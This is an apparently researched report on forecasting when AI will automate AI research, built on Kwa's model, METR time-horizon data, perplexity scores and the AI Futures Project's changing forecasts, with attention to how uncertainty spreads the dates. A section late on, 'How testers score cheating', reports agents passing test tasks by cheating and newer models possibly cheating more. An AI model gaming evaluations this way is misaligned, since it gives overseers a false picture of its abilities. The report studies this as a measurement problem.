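| 2.85 (middle of the range) | 3.5 million-fold | 5.9 | Late 2031 |
| 4.2 | 4.4 billion-fold | 8.7 | Autumn 2034 |

The compute requirement varies by a factor of more than a million, but the dates are less than six years apart because effective compute grows so fast. The starting share matters less. At the middle value of 1/v, starting from 25% gives spring 2032 and starting from 50% gives early 2031. Changing the finishing share has a larger effect than changing the starting share, since a threshold of 90% would bring the date forward to spring 2029 and 99.9% would delay it to mid-2034.

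This version also shows why Aschenbrenner's date is so much earlier than Kwa's. Growth of 13-fold a year adds 4.5 orders of magnitude in four years, close to Aschenbrenner's five, but at the middle value of 1/v the automated share reaches only about 75% by the start of 2028. Davidson's gap also corresponds to the fast end of Kwa's range, where 1/v is 1.5 and going from 20% to 99% automation takes about 8,000 times more effective compute. If 1/v is 2.85, it takes 25 million times more. The match is loose because Davidson counted cognitive work in the whole economy, while Kwa counts only AI research.

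With constant growth, the forecast doesn't need effective compute. At the middle value, the odds of automation rise 2.5-fold a year, and anyone who could observe that rise directly could extend it to 99% and get the same date. Errors in measuring software progress would cancel out if the forecaster had estimated v from the same measurements, but Kwa guessed the two separately, so an error in one moves the date. Replacing his fivefold annual software growth with the 8.4-month halving time, which is 2.7-fold a year, moves the date from late 2031 to autumn 2033.

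### What the short version leaves out

Kwa's published median is later than late 2031. It is late 2032 in the METR note's introduction and mid-2032 in its results, and Kwa says he puts little weight on the exact date.

Three parts of the full model explain most of the difference. Hardware growth slows to 2 times a year in 2030 and gradually to 1.25 times a year by 2058. Researcher numbers double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. Software improvements get harder to find. Automation offsets some of this by making research faster, but its effect is weak. With α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's ranges, multiplying effective labour by 100 increases research output only 2.6-fold. Hardware grows roughly 300-fold over the same seven years, which increases research output about 50-fold.

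Running the full equations forward from January 2026, with every parameter at the middle of its range, gives 99% automation around the end of 2032. Software efficiency grows about fourfold a year in 2028 but less than threefold a year by 2032.

In Kwa's sensitivity tests, the date depended most on β and 1/v. Setting β at 0.9 gave 2034, and the date passed 2036 only when both β and 1/v were high. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hit a wall or people deliberately slowed it. That is a strong conclusion from a model he built in about 15 hours, using educated guesses for the parameters. He thinks testing the model against earlier data isn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

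The logistic curve could also be the wrong shape. As it nears full automation, each 17-fold increase in effective compute (at the middle value) removes about the same fraction of the remaining human work. Kwa finds this intuitive for tasks that continue naturally from coding. But if the last few per cent of the work is choosing research directions, and AI learns that more slowly, 99% automation would arrive later than the curve predicts. Kwa also left out the possibility that AI develops better research judgement than any person, which could bring superhuman research sooner.

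### How much had AI already automated?

In July, Kwa (2026) used data from Anthropic to estimate how much AI was helping its researchers, which bears on the starting share. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard production function implies that research output per person rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

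The uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must make them much faster at it to explain the extra code. In one such case, coding becomes 23 times faster but takes up only 17% of their time, and the uplift is 2.75. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, at only 4.2 times the old speed, and the uplift is 3.1. Kwa points out that this stability is partly a coincidence, because the effect of substitutability nearly vanishes when output has risen by about e², or 7.4 times.

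Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, though. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, code written with AI was perhaps 1.8 times as long. Adjusting for that too lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

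In the February model, an uplift of 2.5 corresponds to an automated share of 60%, while the constant-growth version gives only 40% for that spring. Starting from 60% would move the date from late 2031 to about the start of 2031, so even a large revision to the starting point changes the forecast by less than a year. The correspondence is rough because making each researcher 2.5 times faster helps more than hiring 2.5 times as many. The estimate also covers only one leading company.

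To convert researcher uplift into research speed, Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule that research speed grows as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, a researcher uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires an uplift of 3.5.

### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relates METR's time horizons to compute. It assumes that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve when companies spend compute on experiments. If that spending grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a proportional rate. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. From this, the paper derives that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate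 of compute would also halve the horizon's.

The researchers tested part of the theory on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Each company had trained several sizes with the same algorithms, so the models within a family differed mainly in compute. On log-log axes, horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, and they did not consider the evidence decisive.

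They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. These implied slower compute growth from about 2028, which moved the forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the same horizon came seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implied. The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off was real, the delays would be longer still, and even a one-week horizon at 50% would arrive seven years late instead of two.

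Some of these dates are already outdated. The 2029 date assumed a doubling every seven months, but extrapolating from GPT-6 Astra's horizon at the latest doubling time gives a work-month horizon in April 2027, before the slowdown starts. A slowdown would now mainly delay forecasts with high thresholds. For example, Lifland's estimate of the horizon needed for an Automated Coder is 125 years, which is 12.6 doublings beyond a work week. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach that length in June 2030. If its growth rate halved in January 2029, it would do so in late 2031.

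The recent acceleration in horizon growth is also a problem for the theory that horizon growth follows compute growth, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues had warned that their model would stop working if AI labour, instead of compute, came to drive algorithmic progress. When they included human researchers in the model, they found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

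### The hours behind the compute threshold

Their test also lets us convert effective compute into a time horizon in hours. With the algorithms fixed, the horizon grew as training compute to the power of about 0.45, so doubling the horizon took 4.6 times as much compute. The table applies this rate to Kwa's range, starting from the 5 hours 20 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026.

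| 1/v | Growth in effective compute to reach 99% | Equivalent 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,800-fold | About 200 hours, a little over a work-month |
| 2.85 | 3.5 million-fold | About 5,000 hours, or 2.5 work-years |
| 4.2 | 4.4 billion-fold | About 128,000 hours, or 64 work-years |

The equivalent horizons run from about a month to several decades, close to the range that forecasters have proposed for time horizons. Kwa's model leaves out the time horizon, but he still had to choose a value for v, which raises the same question in different units. To improve the estimate of v, METR suggests guessing how long real research tasks take and using the time horizon to work out which of them AI can do. It also suggests repeating uplift studies over time or counting how many tasks companies automate each year. All of these methods use evidence about what AI can do, because compute alone can't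 show which tasks AI has automated.

The conversion rate may not be stable either. If each doubling of the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, Kwa's 13-fold annual growth would double the horizon every seven months. A doubling every 3.6 months would need effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. Either effective compute is growing far faster than Kwa assumed, or newer training methods produce a longer horizon from the same amount. Data from the Llama and Qwen models can't be used to tell which, because those models predate most of the training on long agent tasks.

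### Cheaper tasks against longer tasks

Most models of this kind treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each unit of compute does on those tasks. His "effective compute" is the compute used to run AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency, and it excludes compute used for training and experiments.

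He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. That would require AI both to become more efficient at tasks it can already do and to learn new ones. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit progress. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more of them. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of research effort has to more than double both efficiency and the amount of research that would be possible with unlimited AI labour.

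Tadepalli estimates both ratios from past growth. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), barely above the required 1. The capability ratio is 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22). Both estimates are very uncertain. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of runaway progress, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

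Knowing the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress would sustain itself, while knowing the growth rate of METR's time horizon, the measure forecasters track most closely, would remove almost none.

To calculate the capability ratio, Tadepalli needed to know how much research a longer horizon automates. He used the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's suite that people had completed, and assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. He found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If the suite's task lengths matched those of AI research, a 40-hour horizon would mean that AI had automated about 96% of that research by September 2026. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. Tadepalli uses only the rate of automation per doubling and makes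 no claim about the level, but the rate depends on the same few long tasks as the 96% figure. He had to leave out tasks that nobody had completed while being timed, most of which are long, so the true rate may be lower. His range goes down to about 30% per doubling.

Kwa's model can't produce this kind of runaway progress anywhere in his parameter ranges. At the middle values, once AI has automated most research, doubling software efficiency increases research output by about 5% and makes the next doubling about 57% harder. Progress continues only because companies add chips and people. The two models differ partly because Kwa attributes most research output to compute for experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out. Tadepalli's simulations overstate the chance of runaway progress if experiments limit research, but Kwa's dates may be too late if AI labour can substitute for experiments.

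### OpenAI's perplexity scores

Outsiders can't see how much effective compute goes into a model, and companies can't measure the algorithmic part directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity instead in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. It applies to the base model, before a company trains it to reason or follow instructions. More effective compute in this first stage of training produces better predictions, so perplexity reflects the combined effect of hardware and algorithms.

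Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Pachocki's description |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
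| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities" expected |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a perplexity limit that none will cross until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he proposed neither a first limit nor a date. He thinks a sudden run of discoveries about how to train base models could come as soon as 2027. He bases this on a similar run he saw in mathematics, and doesn't claim that any particular score would cause it.

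The scores miss much of what forecasters want to know. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was released before GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from reasoning and other training done after the base model. This supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on unhobbling, but it suggests that his count of effective compute was a poor guide to the quality of the base models OpenAI would release by 2025.

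Scores are also hard to compare between companies because token lengths and test texts vary. thezvi notes that OpenAI changed its tokens after GPT-4, which may have distorted its series, and that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the shape of the graph. Microsoft could publish a comparable score for its MAI-2 base model because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and so could use the same test. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

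The forecast date for the next threshold depends on which part of OpenAI's series a forecaster extends. Its base models' scores fell from about 0.9 to 0.76 in roughly a year, after almost three years with little change. At the recent pace, the next 0.06 would take about five months. At the average pace since GPT-4, it would take nearly a year and a half. Some of any text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how much, so the score has an unknown floor. Either estimate could be wrong if the score is already close to it. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but 15% if it is 0.3.

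Pachocki says he doesn't know what abilities will appear at a score of 0.69, and that nobody could have predicted which would appear at earlier levels. Even a reliable date for reaching 0.69 therefore wouldn't be a date for automated research.

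## How uncertain doubling times become uncertain dates

Earlier sections calculated dates from single values, but METR publishes a range around most of its measurements. Putting those ranges into the date formula gives a range of dates. The example here starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on 5 February 2026 and uses the 131-day doubling time that METR fitted to models since 2023. At that rate, reaching a threshold of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, takes 7.4 doublings, or 967 days, which gives a date in September 2028.

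### Carrying each error through the formula

METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day doubling time and a range of 5 to 66 hours for the starting horizon. Nobody has published a range for the threshold, so the table compares a work-month with a work-year.

| What varies | Range | Date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 107 to 161 days | April 2028 to May 2029 | 13 months |
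| Starting horizon | 66 hours to 5 hours | November 2027 to March 2029 | 16 months |
| Threshold | 167 to 2,000 hours | June 2027 to September 2028 | 15 months |

An error in the starting horizon or the threshold adds or removes a fixed number of doublings. The range of starting horizons covers 3.7 doublings, and the gap between a work-month and a work-year is 3.6. An error in the doubling time works differently because it recurs in every doubling. For small errors:

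date error ≈ doublings left × error in doubling time + doubling time × error in doublings left

The doubling-time range of 107 to 161 days spreads the forecast date by 7 months for a threshold of one work-month, 13 months for one work-year, and 25 months for Lifland's threshold of 125 work-years. Uncertainty in the starting horizon spreads the date by 16 months in all three cases. The doubling time becomes the larger source of error for thresholds above roughly three work-years, which are more than about nine doublings away.

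The combined range is narrower than 29 months, the sum of 13 and 16, because the doubling time and the starting horizon are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Forecasters usually combine them with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each at random, with most draws near the middle of its range, and calculates the date. The simulation repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains, say, 95% of the dates. If METR's ranges are 95% intervals and the two draws are independent, the result is about October 2027 to July 2029, or 21 months.

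Forecasters can also draw the threshold at random, but the median date can then be misleading. If half the draws use a work-month threshold and half use a work-year threshold, the dates cluster around June 2027 and September 2028. The median falls in late 2027, when arrival is not especially likely under either threshold.

GPT-6 Astra's later reading gives a work-year date of May 2028, which is consistent with the 21-month range. That date is based on a 110-day doubling time, near the fast end of METR's earlier range. Starting from Astra leaves only 5.6 doublings, so a 54-day uncertainty in the doubling time would spread the date by 10 months instead of 13.

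### Why late dates spread further than early ones

A doubling time of 131 days is a growth rate of 2.8 doublings a year. If the true rate is one doubling a year faster, the work-year horizon arrives in January 2028, eight months early. If it is one doubling a year slower, the horizon arrives in March 2030, 18 months late, and if it is two doublings a year slower, in mid-2035.

The formula divides by the growth rate, so a symmetric error in the rate produces a spread of dates with a long tail of late ones. Faster growth can bring the date no earlier than today, while slower growth can delay it without limit. The effect is small for METR's range of doubling times because the range is narrow. A doubling time of 107 days brings the date forward by about six months, and one of 161 days delays it by about seven. The effect is much larger for forecasters who think growth might slow sharply.

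Forecasters usually report medians because the average date is infinite if there is any chance that growth will stop before the threshold. The median is still finite as long as that chance is below half. But a median doesn't show how likely much later dates are. Two forecasters can share a median of 2028 while one gives a 5% chance to dates after 2035 and the other gives 25%.

### When one mistake moves both inputs

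The simulation above assumed that errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time were independent. They aren't, because the latest measurement usually sets the starting horizon and is also one of the points used to estimate the doubling time. If METR's measurement is too high, the forecast starts too high and the estimated doubling time is too short. Both errors make the forecast date too early.

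Suppose a forecaster fits a line through 11 leading models released at equal intervals over three years, and the true doubling time is 131 days. The newest model's true horizon is 12 hours, but METR measures 24. Starting from 24 hours removes one doubling and brings the date forward by 131 days. The high measurement also makes the line steeper, which shortens the estimated doubling time to about 124 days. Together, these effects bring the date forward by about 174 days, or almost six months.

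The forecaster can halve this error by starting from the fitted line's value on the newest model's release date instead of the model's own reading. Because the line is also fitted to the other ten models, the starting point is then only about a third of a doubling too high, which moves the date by about three months. But the line will understate the newest model's capability if that model really is far ahead of the trend.

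Errors in the human completion times can also change both the starting point and the doubling time if they affect only the longest tasks. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor, such as ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, changes only the starting point.

### What METR's intervals measure

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data collected. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions describes the procedure. The suite's tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. A program draws 80 families at random, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, and refits the logistic curve. Repeating this many times gives many horizons, and their spread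 is the interval.

The result estimates how different the horizon might have been if METR had built other tasks of the same kind. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because only a few tasks were hard enough to show the model's limits, and many of the random draws contain even fewer of them. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. The difference between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, which moves the forecast date by nearly six months.

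The bootstrap resamples families, tasks and attempts, but not models, so it doesn't measure how much the doubling time depends on which models companies released and which ones METR chose to test. A forecaster can include this uncertainty by resampling the models too. The effect would probably be largest for the fit since 2024, which has the fewest models. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's first suggestion that progress had sped up in 2024 rested on six data points. METR later replaced that early estimate with a doubling time of 89 days, for which it gives no interval.

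METR bootstraps each model's horizon separately, although all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite's longest tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, the estimated horizons of all recent models will be too long, and adding more models will not average this error away.

Eight attempts at one task also give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, an AI would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. It actually did so on 83%. More attempts per task would therefore do little to narrow a horizon's interval.

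### Fitting window and curve

An interval applies only to the analysis that produced it. METR's range of 107 to 161 days excludes its doubling times since 2024 (89 days) and since 2019 (196 days). The range covers uncertainty about the slope for models since 2023, not about which year to start from. The choice of starting year moves the work-year date by 26 months, twice the spread from the interval.

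When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 became 131 days, just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR notes that this agreement is weaker than it seems, because the interval describes the variation expected from a completely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

Jonas Moss's re-analysis shows how the choice of curve affects the range of forecast dates. It uses a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown, updates them all with the task results, and gives a probability distribution for the date directly. His straight line and upward-bending curve fitted equally well, so a forecaster with no other reason to choose between them should use a range of dates that covers both. For a horizon of 125 years, that range is 63 months wide, compared with 28 months for the straight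 line alone.

METR's March note says that a fully Bayesian model was too large a change to include. Nguyen and Fithian's non-Bayesian model is an independent check on METR's intervals. For some AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, its estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Those AIs are near the start of the post-2023 trend line, where changing an estimate affects the slope as much as changing one at the end.

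### Settings of the logistic curve

METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails one, the fit can account for the failure only by flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

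METR tried about ten other curves. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope. For Opus 4.6, the time horizon varied across the reasonable alternatives by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%.

METR also tested the effect of errors in the human times. It estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of about three of the true task length, and that 80% of the estimates it used for tasks without timings were within a factor of about four. Tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to be among the longest recorded, so the longest times are probably too long on average. METR added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to a suite with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, but the uncertainty is large. Adding as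 much error as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

Finally, METR repeated the analysis without the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because it had done very well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

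The table gives Opus 4.6's horizon in each version and the resulting delay to the work-year date, assuming the doubling time stays at 131 days.

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours | – |
| Perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours | 2 months |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 months |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 3 months |
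| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 3 months |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |

All these horizons are inside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so each change looks small compared with the sampling error. But they all move the date in the same direction and suggest that the published horizon was probably too long, whereas sampling error could equally have made it too long or too short.

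The delays in the table are also too small, because most of these changes reduce the newest horizons much more than the old ones, which also lengthens the doubling time. The earlier line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had a doubling time of 138 days and reached a work-year in November 2028. Replacing 12 hours with 5 hours 20 minutes gives a doubling time of 163 days and a date of November 2029. Less than half of that year's delay comes from the lower starting point, and the rest from slower growth.

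The lowest figure may be too low. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes in February, horizons must have doubled every 72 days to reach GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours by early September, which is faster than any trend METR has fitted. But the two estimates come from different suites, so part of the increase could come from a difference between the scales.

METR's correction also leaves out failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would roughly cancel the correction's 25% to 40% reduction in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. The two wouldn't cancel for older models, because METR found that errors in human times had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%, which would add at most about two months to the 16-month spread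 in forecast dates from the starting horizon.

### How testers score cheating

When an agent passes a task by cheating, testers can count the run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Each option gives a horizon at least as long as the one before it. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them and decide the scores. METR does this before fitting the curve, so the bootstrap treats the scores as fixed.

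In June 2026 METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not consider the figures robust. The lowest and highest differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months at 131 days per doubling. This spread is wider than Opus 4.6's confidence interval and much larger than any of the changes in METR's March note. The highest value is about nine times as long as the longest tasks in the suite, so it depends almost entirely on extending the curve beyond the data.

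Cheating could also change the slope. If newer models cheat more often, counting their cheating runs as successes will exaggerate growth. Counting all of those runs as failures could understate it, because some of the models might have been able to solve the task honestly.

A forecaster can allow for such choices by using judgement to widen the statistical range. METR did this for Anthropic's acceleration, widening a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times to a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the earlier calculation of when the horizon at 80% success reaches a work-month, the wider range increases the spread of dates from seven months to ten.

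### Which data would narrow the date

If new models arrive at the same pace and the trend stays straight, a fourth year of data should reduce the random error in the trend's slope, and therefore in the doubling time, by about a third. The target would also be 2.8 doublings closer. Together, these changes would reduce the spread in forecast dates due to the doubling time from 13 months to about five, but the forecast would give a year less notice.

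More long tasks would reduce the uncertainty in the starting horizon. When METR added long tasks for TH1.1, its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours, which removed 1.4 doublings of uncertainty, or about six months at 131 days per doubling. METR's new suite extends the range of task lengths further, and Kinniment and colleagues include separate robustness checks and diagnostics for its time horizons.

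Timing people on the long tasks would improve the estimates of both the level and the slope. Lee calculates that, at METR's minimum rate of pay, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000. Recruiting people may be harder than paying them, since many programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend several weeks on a test. Timing three people on each of the 26 untimed long tasks in TH1.1 would cost less, about $31,000 to $117,000 in basic pay, because those tasks take 8 to 30 hours each.

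Evidence about the threshold would narrow the date most. At 131 days per doubling, raising the threshold from one work-month to Lifland's 125 work-years delays the date by almost four years, and better measurements of the horizon would not reduce that difference. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's real work would add another 22 months if it stays constant.

Companies could supply this evidence by testing each new model on the same sample of their researchers' past tasks and recording how long each task took the researchers. OpenAI's published success rates are the closest available evidence, but the mix of tasks behind them can change. A fixed sample would show whether horizons on real work grow at the same rate as METR's, and which METR horizon corresponds to a day or a month of a researcher's job.

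Such a sample would still favour work with a clear result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests but thought that fully understanding AI's abilities would take much more work. It can take months to find out whether a model chose the right research direction. A company that tested this skill in 2026 would have to wait until 2027 to score the answers, and by then it would probably have replaced the model.

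## The AI Futures Project's forecasts, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project has published five main forecasts since April 2025, changing its unit, threshold or milestone each time. The same few people wrote them and usually explained the changes. The published numbers are often enough to estimate how many months of each shift in the forecast date came from new evidence about AI and how many from a different way of measuring AI progress.

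| Release | Unit and threshold | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 80% time horizon, or a benchmark plus "gaps" | Superhuman coder | 2027 or 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Effective compute, matched to an 80% horizon of 3 years (Kokotajlo) or 125 years (Lifland) | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early or mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | The same, with Kokotajlo's horizon cut to 1 year | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
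| August 2026 | Effective compute, matched to coding uplift, revenue or horizon | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI-driven speed-up of progress, put at 1.7 times | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

### April 2025: two routes to a superhuman coder

According to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each doing research coding 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. An Automated Coder only has to match the company's human coders working without AI, so it should arrive somewhat earlier.

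One method was the time-horizon model that titotal later criticised. The effect of its threshold on the forecast date depended on the assumed growth curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, raising the threshold from one work-month to 125 work-years delays the forecast by 11 months, before counting any help from AI. If all doublings take equal time, the delay is almost four years.

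The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added time for AI to close the remaining gaps in its abilities, such as working in large codebases or without quick feedback. With this method, the forecaster has to guess the size of each gap instead of choosing a single time horizon as the threshold.

With median settings, these models put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. Most of the team expected it later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly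 an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

Lifland's own median was 2030, later than the model's result for him of December 2028, because he had added time for mistakes he hadn't found. Correcting such mistakes after titotal's critique moved the time-horizon model's median by 27 months, and none of that change came from new evidence about AI.

### December 2025: a five-year change, mostly from modelling

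The AI Futures Model projects effective compute from a company's chips, staff and AI assistance. It uses METR's time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The forecaster extends the trend of time horizon against effective compute until the horizon reaches the chosen threshold, then finds when the company will have that much effective compute.

With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model forecast the superhuman coder for January 2027 and the new one for December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the difference into parts, rounding most of them to whole years.

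| What changed | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected | 7 months | New data |
| Other parameter estimates | 5 months | Mostly judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 24 months | Model |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 12 months | Projection |
| Research now needs compute for experiments | 12 months | Model |

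New measurements account for about an eighth of the delay. The choice of unit explains none of it, because both models used METR's time horizon. The largest part of the delay comes partly from a flaw in the old model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, each improvement is harder to find than the last. The group also lowered its estimates of how much AI would help in the meantime, and about half of that reduction came from correcting the averaging bug described earlier.

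The five-year gap is between the superexponential versions of the old and new models. If every doubling takes the same amount of time, the old model's forecast is September 2028, which is 20 months later than its superexponential forecast and 39 months earlier than the new model's.

The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Lifland's median went from 2030 to 2032. The new model gave him late 2030, and he added about a year and a half to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data at companies. The December post puts his median in mid-2032, but the April 2026 post reports that same median as the start of 2032. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that his own forecast had moved from roughly 2027 to 2029. He intuitively expected full coding automation in less than five years, but he mostly deferred to the model.

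Kokotajlo's forecast also depended heavily on the doubling time. With equal doublings, it gave 2034 for an Automated Coder, and using the recent doubling time of about four months moved that to 2030. In the simple date formula, getting from Claude Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon to three work-years takes 13.7 doublings, so cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to four saves only 20 months. The model's date probably moved further because it assumes that compute and staff will grow more slowly in the 2030s, which lengthens any doublings left until then.

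### April 2026: faster doublings and a lower threshold

Kokotajlo changed both his doubling time and his threshold in April, so the effects of the two changes have to be separated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour. The table shows how long it would take to get from a one-hour horizon to each threshold, assuming every doubling takes the same amount of time.

| Threshold | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
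|---|---|---|
| 3 work-years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 work-year | 60 months | 44 months |

The two changes together save 25 months. The lower threshold accounts for six of them at the new doubling time or nine at the old one, and the shorter doubling time accounts for the other 16 to 19. His median moved by only about 18 months because his curve already made the later doublings shorter. Dividing those 18 months in the same proportions gives about five for the threshold and 13 for the doubling time.

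Lifland's forecast is a useful comparison because the post mentions no change to his threshold. He cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Reaching 125 work-years from one hour takes 17.9 doublings, so shortening each by a month brings the date forward by about a year and a half. His median moved by close to that amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

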